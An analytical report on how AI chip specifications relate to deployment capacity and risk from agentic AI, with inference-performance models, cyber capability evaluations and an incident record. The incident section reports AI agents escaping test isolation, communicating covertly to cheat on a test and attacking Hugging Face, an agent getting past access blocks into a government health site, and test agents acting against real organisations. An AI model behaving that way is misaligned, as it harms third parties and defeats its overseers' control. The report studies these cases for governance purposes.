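# Which hardware characteristics best track risk from inference-heavy and agentic AI deployment

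## The four hardware measures and what running AI agents requires of them

Large AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A developer first uses the chips to train a model, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. The developer, its customers or anyone else who holds the weights can then run the finished model, which engineers call inference. Governments care about the hardware because a capable model can help with cyberattacks or weapons as well as ordinary work, and because chips are physical goods that officials can count and stop at a border. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. According to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation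 used in training to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

Both approaches count arithmetic, and both were developed around training. Inference has since become a large computing load, and agents generate much of it. An agent is a model working in a loop. The model writes an instruction, a program carries it out (by searching files or running code, for example), and the result goes back to the model, until the task ends. Someone who already has a capable model can run a thousand agents without a training run if they have enough hardware. Four measures describe that hardware: how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it reads memory, how much memory it has, and how fast its chips exchange data. Which of these best indicates how much dangerous activity the hardware could support depends on what a chip does while an agent runs.

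### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a program crashes. The model receives text that includes the question, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps part of the code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are pieces roughly the size of a short word.

The chip begins with prefill, processing the whole input, many tokens at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken prefill to training and describe it as often compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. Prefill also produces the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (the "keys" and "values") for every token so far, so the chip can relate a new token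 to all the earlier text without processing that text again. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Then comes decode, in which the model writes its answer one token after another. No token can start before the previous one exists. For every single token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, and the request's whole KV cache as well. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the arithmetic at about two operations per byte of weights read, which is very little. How little becomes clear from the roofline model, a standard formula in computer engineering:

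attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth, and I the number of operations the task performs per byte read. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU, can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a task needs about 412 operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units fully occupied. Decode for a single user performs two operations per byte, so it reaches 9.6 trillion operations per second, about 0.5% of the peak. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialised inference chips, simulated an H100 (the H200's predecessor) with half of its processor cores removed and found that decode took only 22% longer.

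Operators reduce this waste by batching, or decoding several requests together. The chip reads the weights once per step and uses them for every request in the batch. According to Zhao and Liu (2026) in *Heterogeneous Computing*, applying a weight matrix with m rows and d columns to L tokens at once takes 2mdL operations and moves md + dL + mL numbers. For a large matrix, the chip therefore performs about two operations per number moved with one token and close to two hundred with a hundred tokens.

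Batching does not reduce KV cache reads per request, because each request has its own cache. Attention, which compares the new token with the cached ones, performs few operations per byte regardless of batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At long context, the cache is about as large as the weights or larger, and the chip rereads it at every step. Agents have long contexts, so a batch of them requires enough memory capacity to hold all their caches and enough bandwidth to read them all for every round of tokens.

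In the example the model now writes a command to run the program's test suite. The tests run on an ordinary processor, and for this agent the GPU has nothing to do. But the agent's KV cache still exists, and the operator has to put it somewhere. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Idleness is Relative*, describe three options:

- keep the cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the GPU's processor, where it takes space from other agents;
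- move it to the server's ordinary memory (DRAM) and pay for the transfer both ways;
- drop it, and repeat the prefill when the agent comes back.

The right choice depends on how long the tool takes, which can be anywhere from milliseconds to minutes and which nobody knows in advance. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes that tools report their progress while they run, so that the serving software doesn't have to predict how long they will take. *TripleKV* (2026) shows what goes wrong without such reports, using an example in which agent A makes a tool call while agent B competes for the same GPU. The serving program vLLM evicts A's idle cache, and both agents then queue while their caches move from disk to DRAM to the GPU. Another system, TokenCake, brings A's cache back early, so A resumes on time, but the memory reserved for A blocks B until A finishes.

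Some pauses are longer because a person has to approve the agent's next action, such as sending an email or changing a file. Operators give up serving capacity to preserve or restore the waiting agent's cache, and *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) attributes that lost capacity to the approval step. Operators who let agents act without asking avoid the loss.

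When the test results arrive, the software appends them to the conversation and the next turn starts. If the KV cache is still stored, the chip needs to prefill only the new tokens. The share of input tokens whose stored results the chip can reuse is the prefix cache hit rate. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that this rate can approach 100% in a long session, because each turn's input consists of the previous input and output plus a little new material. If the cache is gone, the chip must prefill the entire conversation again. That work grows with the square of the conversation's length, whereas the time to reload a cache from DRAM grows only in proportion to the length. According to Xia and colleagues, reloading is several times cheaper than prefilling again for long contexts. An operator short of memory therefore needs more arithmetic, so the four measures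 are less separate in practice than they appear on a specification sheet.

### What each measure counts

Peak FLOP/s is the maximum number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second at a stated number precision. The precision matters because a chip handles 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Advertised figures can also assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second on that assumption, but the peak for ordinary dense matrices is half that, 989.5 trillion.

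US export rules turn this measure into a score called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines TPP in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is the dense speed on the data sheet. For the H200 at 16 bits, the score is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. Where precisions give different scores, the highest counts.

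The TPP formula doesn't include memory, so TPP is the same for the H100 and H200. Both chips contain the same processor die, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), but the H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. This gives the H200 nearly double the memory capacity and 1.4 times the bandwidth. In NVIDIA's own comparison, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The speedup exceeds the bandwidth ratio partly because the H200's larger memory held a batch of 32 requests, while the H100 ran 8.

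Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can read from its memory. It limits decode most of all. Bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. A measure of arithmetic speed may therefore track a chip's decoding speed less well with each generation, even though it once tracked general usefulness fairly well.

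Memory capacity is the number of bytes a chip or server can hold ready for use. It determines whether a model fits and how many KV caches fit beside it. Zhao and Liu express the requirement as a capacity footprint per request. For a single layer, this is 2dL + md/B, where 2dL is the request's own cache over L tokens and md/B is its share of the weights in a batch of B requests. The whole batch therefore needs room for one copy of the layer's weights and B separate caches.

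Mixture-of-experts models make memory capacity even scarcer. They use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic, but all the parameters must be in memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* notes that a frontier model of this kind needs several GPUs for memory capacity alone. The buyer also gets those GPUs' arithmetic units, whether or not there is work for them.

Interconnect means the links between chips. Fast links join the chips within a server or rack (scale-up), and slower network links join one server to another (scale-out). The H200's scale-up link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes per second. Interconnect matters for running an agent when the model is too large for one chip, because the chips that share it must exchange results for every token. It also matters when an operator runs prefill and decode on separate servers and must move the KV cache between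 them.

How much the links between chips limit inference depends on whether one measures bandwidth or delay. Zhao and Liu rank link bandwidth after memory bandwidth and capacity as a bottleneck, because the data passing between chips rarely fills a link like NVLink, though they expect larger models to come close. Ma and Patterson are more concerned with delay, because decode sends many small messages, and the time each takes to arrive matters more than the link's bandwidth. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of decode speed, likewise describes hardware by compute, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay in synchronising chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines interconnect bandwidth as the sum of the transfer rates of all a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links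 inside the package, so two chips with the same interconnect bandwidth could differ a good deal in delay.

| Measure | H200 | What it most often limits for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s (dense, 16-bit) | 989.5 trillion per second | Prefill of new text, and of old text after a lost cache |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB per second | Speed of decode |
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | Size of model, number and length of contexts, caches kept through tool calls |
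| Interconnect (NVLink) | 900 GB per second | Models spread over several chips |

### Training needs one machine, deployment can use many

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. After each step, the chips must combine the corrections they have computed and share the updated weights, so one slow link delays them all. In deployment, each server can hold its own copy of the model and answer requests without exchanging data with the others, so the servers can be in different buildings or belong to different companies.

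A hardware shortage therefore delays training but limits how many agents an actor can run. A developer with half the chips needs roughly twice as long to finish a training run and has no finished model until then, while an actor with half the servers can start today with about half as many agents. Running agents also has no natural end point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the computation used to serve a popular model can exceed its training computation by several orders of magnitude, though a single request needs far less than training does.

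However, a group of chips can work independently only if it can hold the whole model. A model that needs eight chips to fit also needs fast links among them. A hundred single chips in a hundred different offices could run it only very slowly, if at all. Interconnect therefore matters within the smallest group of chips that can hold the model, and much less beyond it. The size of that group depends mostly on memory capacity per chip.

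### Four parts of deployment capacity

Deployment capacity, meaning what an actor can run with given hardware, depends on four things: whether the model fits on the hardware, how many agents can run at once, how fast each agent works, and how many tokens or how much computation each task can use (its inference budget).

A hypothetical example shows how the hardware measures limit how many agents a chip can run and how fast they run. A conventional model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB of an H200's 141 GB of memory. If each agent's KV cache has grown to 20 GB, three agents fit in the remaining 71 GB. To generate one token for each agent, the chip reads the weights and all three caches, a total of 130 GB, which takes 27 milliseconds at 4.8 TB per second. Each agent therefore gets at most 37 tokens per second, and the three together get about 111. Over eight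 hours of uninterrupted decoding, each agent could generate slightly more than a million tokens for its task. Real systems fall short of these limits.

Doubling the chip's peak FLOP/s would barely speed up decode, because the multiplications with the weights take only about 0.2 milliseconds of each 27-millisecond step, and attention adds far too little computation to close the gap. Prefill would run up to twice as fast. Doubling the bandwidth instead would make the same three agents run twice as fast. Doubling only the memory capacity would make room for ten agents, but each would slow to about 18 tokens per second because the chip would have ten caches to read. Total output would still rise by about 60%. Buyers would therefore rank these chips differently depending on whether they want many slower agents or a few fast ones.

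An inference budget is speed multiplied by time, so slow hardware can provide a large budget to anyone willing to wait. Ma and Patterson note that batch or offline work does not need low latency. But an attacker who must act before a defender reacts cannot make up for slow decoding by waiting longer.

These quantities also depend on software choices such as quantisation and scheduling. Quantisation, or storing weights in fewer bits, would cut the 70 GB model to 35 GB and make room for five agents instead of three, though it might reduce quality. Xia and colleagues wrote a scheduler, MORI, that keeps the caches of busy agents in HBM and moves those of idle agents to DRAM. Under heavy load, on workloads built from real coding sessions, it produced 64% more output on average than the best existing offloading method on the same machines. Part of that gain came from DRAM outside the GPU, which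 most discussions of AI chips leave out. A typical server with eight H100s has about 1 TB of DRAM, compared with 640 GB of HBM.

### What makes a measure a good proxy

Even a perfect estimate of deployment capacity would not measure harm, which also depends on what the model can do, what safeguards surround it and who uses it for what. An H200 has the same specifications whether it serves a customer helpline or a group writing malware. Only memory capacity gives some hint about the model, because a small memory rules out a very large model, and quantisation weakens even that hint. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that training computation is also not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be, and recommends using it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Chip specifications are even less direct indicators of harm, because they describe neither the model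 nor its use.

Regulators and forecasters still use these measures as proxies for a quantity they cannot measure directly: the number, speed and persistence of the agents that an actor could use to cause harm. A good proxy should rise and fall with that quantity, be measurable by outsiders, be hard for manufacturers to design around, and catch little harmless use.

Measurement is the easiest of these to satisfy, at least for a chip in a laboratory, though it is much harder to establish what happens inside a running data centre. The 2026 US rule on exports to China, which covers the H200 and similar chips, requires an independent laboratory to confirm TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory inside the chip's package before shipment.

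Earlier hardware measures have failed to meet the other requirements. By 2006, an older US score for computers, composite theoretical performance, had come to rate machines built from cheap, widely available microprocessors as equal to special-order vector supercomputers of much greater military significance, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The chip controls of October 2022 included a limit on interconnect speed, and NVIDIA designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed below it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Officials believed that those chips could train AI models nearly as well as the forbidden ones, and a year later they dropped the interconnect criterion.

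They also wanted to lower the TPP limit, so that buyers could not make up for weaker chips by using more of them. According to CSET, a lower limit alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added two criteria, the processing performance per unit of chip area and whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

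## How harm depends on running capacity: capability tests and incidents

How chips compare depends on which part of deployment capacity matters most for harm: the choice of model, the number of agents, their speed or their inference budgets. The evidence comes from tests in which evaluators vary the inference budget and record how often the agent succeeds, and from incidents in which agents entered real systems. Nearly all of it concerns cyberattacks.

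### What a larger budget buys

Until late 2025, letting an AI agent run longer in a test made little difference to the result, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular reported that this had changed. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a private set of hacking exercises, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own set. Success rates rose with the budget for older models, and rose more for models released in November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

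The rise was roughly logarithmic: each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If an attacker spending 50 million tokens on each of a long list of targets lost half its hardware, it could still attack the whole list with 25 million tokens per target. It would then succeed about 25% of the time and keep more than four-fifths of its successes, whereas attacking half the list with 50 million tokens per target would keep only half. If it could take twice as long, it could still spend 50 million tokens on every target and lose no successes.

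Agents fail at harder tasks when their token budget is below a minimum. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. Hour-long tasks needed millions of tokens and week-long ones billions. AISI's exercise The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

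A test with a low token cap can make a model look much safer than it is. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because in May 2026 the longest task in the set took 12 hours. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that rules based on training computation miss this effect, because the same weights give different capabilities at different inference budgets.

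These attempts are inexpensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's hard challenges cost up to $20, and a few cost nearly $100.

Converting such budgets into chip counts is harder, because AISI counts total tokens, which normally include what the agent reads as well as what it writes. In the H200 example from the previous section, each agent decodes 37 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent making a 100-million-token attempt would spend seven and a half hours writing if 1% of the tokens were output, and a month if all of them were. The first case puts much more of the load on prefill or stored caches, while the second puts nearly all of it on memory bandwidth.

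### Where more tokens stop helping

Larger budgets did not help on HealthBench, a set of health questions, where every model AISI tested reached its plateau within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Gains may therefore be smaller in work on biological weapons, where checking an idea can take a laboratory experiment, but this is a guess because AISI's budget tests did not cover such work.

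Even in hacking, the token budget for each run can be too large. Irregular measures cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult challenges, this cost falls as the budget grows, then rises because the later tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker watching costs would stop such runs and start new ones, so the number of attempts would matter more than the budget for each.

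Defenders seem to get less from extra tokens than attackers do, though the evidence here comes from only two benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs and calculated what each would have scored if it had stopped at a lower budget. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with both money and tokens. On BOTS v1, in which the agent investigates an intrusion from computer logs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some runs that did worse. Extra spending on BOTS v1 often went to more searches after the agent had missed the important clue.

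The choice of model matters at least as much as the budget. Evaluators have run The Last Ones on a series of models with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Some of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The results come from two AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

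| Model | Weights | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | 6 | Not given |

Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but a range from none to six at the same budget is hard to attribute to chance. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled even though it had tokens left. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

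Better models can also complete tasks with fewer tokens. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks, each of which takes an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, well below what the general relation between human time and tokens would suggest. The minimum budget for a task therefore depends on the models available at the time, and AISI expects it may change.

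These results don't measure how an agent's speed affects its success. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The reported limit is on tokens, so an agent that needs a week can score as well as one that needs an hour. The slower agent might fail against a security team that detects and removes intruders. AISI plans tests with monitoring and real-time response, which would give the first direct measure of how much decoding speed helps an attacker.

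### More inference per task, fewer tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that heavy use of inference should limit the harm a new model can do at first. He made the case in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, as Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the model, perhaps millions of them by an estimate Ord takes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The number that can run at once is

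copies = C / c

where C is the computation available per second and c is the computation each copy uses per second. Compare two equally capable models, one that owes its ability to a larger training run and one that gets there by using 100 times as much inference on each task. The second has a c that is 100 times larger, so on the same chips it can handle only 1% as many tasks.

Ord adds that an operator could instead keep the same number of copies and run each one 100 times more slowly. Either way, the same amount of work gets done per day. The hardware fixes the total deployment capacity, and the operator divides it among the number of agents, their speed and their budgets. A thief who steals the weights still has to pay for inference, which makes the theft less valuable to someone who wants to run the model at scale.

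The argument is weaker for someone with only a few tasks. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information that would help them obtain chemical or biological weapons. That person doesn't need a million copies of a model, and could use 100,000 times the usual computation on a single problem. Inference scaling then increases the danger, because it makes more models good enough to help, including ones trained with less computation.

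Ord's earlier essay offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the inference would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against benchmark results and found nearly the same ratio. Reducing training tenfold requires about 1.4 tenfold increases in inference, though the token counts given for one benchmark imply a figure closer to 1.2. The two sources disagree about how far inference can substitute for training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period, and models with more training scored higher at any given amount of inference. If that holds for dangerous tasks, an actor whose hardware can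 run only small models cannot compensate indefinitely by running them longer.

The larger objection to the copies argument is that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard collection of benchmarks at a fixed score drops about 73-fold per year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in inference in 13 months. A more cautious estimate in the same article, 27-fold per year, makes it 17 months. Because these estimates measure prices, they include savings from newer chips, which don't help an actor who has to keep the old ones. But much of the drop comes from smaller or more efficient models, which any existing chip can run.

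The hacking tests contain examples of both effects. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Opus, at the developers' advertised prices. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones, so it needs up to a billion tokens per completed attack, whereas the later version of Mythos Preview needs at most about 170 million. An actor who switches from Kimi K3 to that version of Mythos Preview can expect roughly six times as many successes from the same number of tokens, although each token may take more computation.

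Ord's argument holds best for the first months after a new ability appears, when it is expensive and the stock of chips is nearly fixed. A limit on hardware then restricts how widely anyone can use the ability. After a year or so, the same chips may run many more agents at that level, and a rule that counts only chips will not account for the increase.

### The incident record

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of deliberate misuse. In September 2025 attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They got into some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic said that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work and, at the peak, had made thousands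 of requests, often several per second, Fortune (2025) reported.

Those figures leave out the number of agents, tokens and chips, so we can only guess at the hardware. If three requests arrived per second and each produced 500 tokens, the total would be 1,500 tokens per second, the output of about 14 H200s in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model. Claude's size is not public and prefill would add to the load, so the real number of chips could easily be several times larger. It would still be a few servers, a tiny part of what a large AI company runs. The attackers didn't need to own any of them, because they used Anthropic's service through accounts that the company later banned.

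Several requests per second is more than one agent would usually make, so multiple agents were probably working in parallel. A single agent could have gone through the 30 targets one after another, but this would have given the targets and Anthropic more time to notice.

The incident with the most agents was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People at first believed that one or two agents were responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and put the number at roughly 700, which OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

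METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the number grew. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of those joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that METR judges they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Of the incidents here, this one gives the most direct evidence that many agents can do things one agent cannot.

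The attack itself may not have needed 700 agents. METR's judgement about milestones concerns the group's wider efforts to cheat on the test, which led to the attack. OpenAI counted roughly 17,600 attacker actions, and Hugging Face said the activity lasted five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. That averages about one action every 25 seconds, which one or two agents could keep up. The peak must have been busier, because METR places the start of the attack on July 11 and its decline on July 12. The quality of the model mattered too. The main driver was an unreleased research model, with the released GPT-5.6 Sol also involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The total computation is unknown. METR calls the agents' transcripts extremely long, but OpenAI withheld some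 quantitative detail.

A month earlier, on June 18, 2026, a single OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. Officials said that it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The agent was doing an ordinary job, which Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes as a health research task. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. The number of tokens the agent used is unknown, but a single agent normally uses only part of one server, and nothing about that server would have distinguished it from thousands of others doing the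 same kind of work.

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and found that some agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the discovery to those transfers, not to how much computation the agents were using.

### Which harms grow with the number of agents

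Breaking into one weakly defended network takes one capable agent and less than $100. An actor with less hardware can take longer, as long as nobody is defending the network. The model is the most demanding requirement, so hardware matters mainly because the actor needs enough memory to hold a capable model, unless they can rent access to one. Some open-weight models run on home machines. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, finds that people without hacking experience can now use commercial agents for such work. A limit on an actor's total hardware would have to be extremely low to prevent this kind of break-in. The same is true of Ord's example of a person looking for help with a weapon, if a model able to give that help exists.

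In mass intrusion, by contrast, the number of victims depends on how many targets the agents can work through before defenders fix the flaw they are exploiting, so both the number of agents and their speed matter. The agents can run on separate servers without fast links between them, and they don't all have to run at once. RAND's researchers saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. An actor with few chips can therefore achieve over time some of what a larger actor does in a day, unless the victims clean up their systems in between.

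Influence operations probably depend even more on the number of tasks run and less on the budget for each one. Writing a persuasive post takes few tokens, and the effect, if there is one, would come from keeping thousands of accounts active for months. The budget tests described above did not measure the effect of such sustained activity. If small models are good enough for this work, total memory bandwidth would matter a good deal, and the ability to hold a frontier model in memory would hardly matter.

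Automated AI research would need the most hardware of any of these risks. It would take many agents with large budgets, plus more chips to run the experiments they design. Ord points to AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind trained to play Go. It repeatedly played thousands of games using a compute-intensive search, then trained on the results so that it could play better without the search. It played 29 million games in 40 days. Ord thinks a similar loop might work for language models but is not sure. Such a loop alternates between inference and training, and the training requires fast connections between chips, which ordinary deployment can do without.

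A single agent can cause an accident like the one in Australia, but how often such accidents happen depends on how many agents are running. If a fraction p of runs goes badly wrong, the chance of at least one accident in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nobody knows p, but if it were one in a million, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have an accident about once every three years, and a company with 10 million runs a day would have about ten every day. The Hugging Face case suggests that this formula can understate the risk, because agents that can communicate do not fail independently.

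## What performance models predict from chip specifications

Engineers can estimate how many agents a server will run, and how fast, before anyone builds it, by combining the chip's specifications with the dimensions of an AI model in formulas. Some formulas need very little information. For example, *Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling* (2025) presents a framework, LIFE, that works from specifications such as arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. *LIMINAL*, from NVIDIA's research group, covers all four hardware measures.

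### The time for one step

LIMINAL deals only with decode. Slightly simplified, its formula for the length of a step (one new token for every request in the batch) is

T = max( F / (N × P), M / (N × B) ) + S × d

N is the number of chips working together, P is each chip's peak arithmetic speed, and B is each chip's memory bandwidth. F is the number of operations in the step. M is the number of bytes the chips must read, including the weights and every request's KV cache. S is the number of times per step that the chips must stop to combine their results, and d is the delay each time.

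The formula takes the larger of the two times in the brackets, not their sum, because a chip can calculate with one block of weights while it reads the next. The waiting time is added because the chips are idle until the results arrive. An operator can reduce this waiting by splitting the batch in two and calculating with one half while the other half's results are in transit. For that case, Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, count only the longer of the calculation and communication times.

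Each agent receives 1/T tokens per second, and a batch of n agents receives n/T in total. The batch also has to fit in memory:

W + n × c ≤ N × C

Here W is the size of the weights, c the size of one agent's KV cache, and C the memory capacity of one chip.

### What LIMINAL finds

Memory capacity comes first because hardware can't serve a model that doesn't fit in its memory. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B needs 881 GB to serve 32 users with 64K tokens (about 65,000) of context each, with all numbers stored at 8 bits. More than half of that is KV cache. Holding all 881 GB would take twelve H100s or seven H200s. At 128K tokens, the requirement rises to 1,385 GB. DeepSeek-V3 is larger, with 671 billion parameters, but it compresses its KV cache and needs only 694 GB and 762 GB in the same two cases.

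Once the model fits in memory, memory bandwidth does the most to speed up each user's tokens. Doubling or quadrupling it from that of HBM3, the memory in the H100, gives very large gains. Beyond that, the gains shrink because the chips spend more of each step waiting for one another. Peak FLOP/s rarely matters in LIMINAL's results. With small batches, the chips use at most 1% of their matrix arithmetic capacity. Peak FLOP/s matters only in a few cases with large batches and short contexts, such as DeepSeek-V3 serving many brief conversations.

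The delay between chips matters most for very fast agents. When chips divide every layer among themselves, they usually have to synchronise twice per layer, or 252 times per token for Llama 405B's 126 layers. These waits add a quarter of a millisecond per token if each lasts one microsecond, and 2.5 milliseconds if each lasts ten. Since 128 chips with HBM3 need only about 0.8 milliseconds to read the weights and one 128K-token cache, the longer delay would leave them idle for three-quarters of the time. *LIMINAL* reports substantial gains from cutting the delay below 2.5 microseconds, and larger ones when memory is faster.

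The highest speeds therefore require synchronisation delays of about a microsecond, but an operator can run the model with longer ones. In the same simulations, 128 chips with slow synchronisation still gave a single user faster output than eight chips with a delay of only 0.2 microseconds.

*Serving Intelligence*, a later work by LIMINAL co-author Sankaralingam, shows another benefit of linking more chips than a model needs. In its results, eight chips serving DeepSeek-V3 produce 1,800 tokens per second in total and 63 per user, which implies about 28 users. With 128 linked chips, the total is 114,000 and each user gets 42, which implies about 2,700 users. Sixteen separate eight-chip servers would hold only about 450 users, because each server would need its own copy of the weights. Linking chips beyond the smallest group that can hold a model is therefore more valuable than it first seems,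 at least when the weights fill most of that group's memory.

### When a chip stops waiting for memory

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read (I in the roofline formula), rises with batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) shows that for a layer with 16-bit weights, it equals the number of requests in the batch, because each weight takes up two bytes and each request uses it for two operations.

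NVIDIA made both the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market, but the two chips differ widely in their ratio of compute to memory bandwidth. *FastGRPO* (2025) lists the H800 at 3.35 TB per second of bandwidth and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Its dense speed is half that, so it can perform about 295 dense operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The H20 performs 148 trillion dense operations per second and reads 4 TB per second, which gives 37 operations per byte.

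Memory bandwidth therefore limits the H800 up to a batch of about 295 requests, and the H20 up to about 37. Below 37 requests, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is about 19% faster although it has only 15% of the H800's peak arithmetic speed. Above 37, larger batches don't increase the H20's throughput. The H800 catches up at about 44 requests and is nearly seven times as fast at 295.

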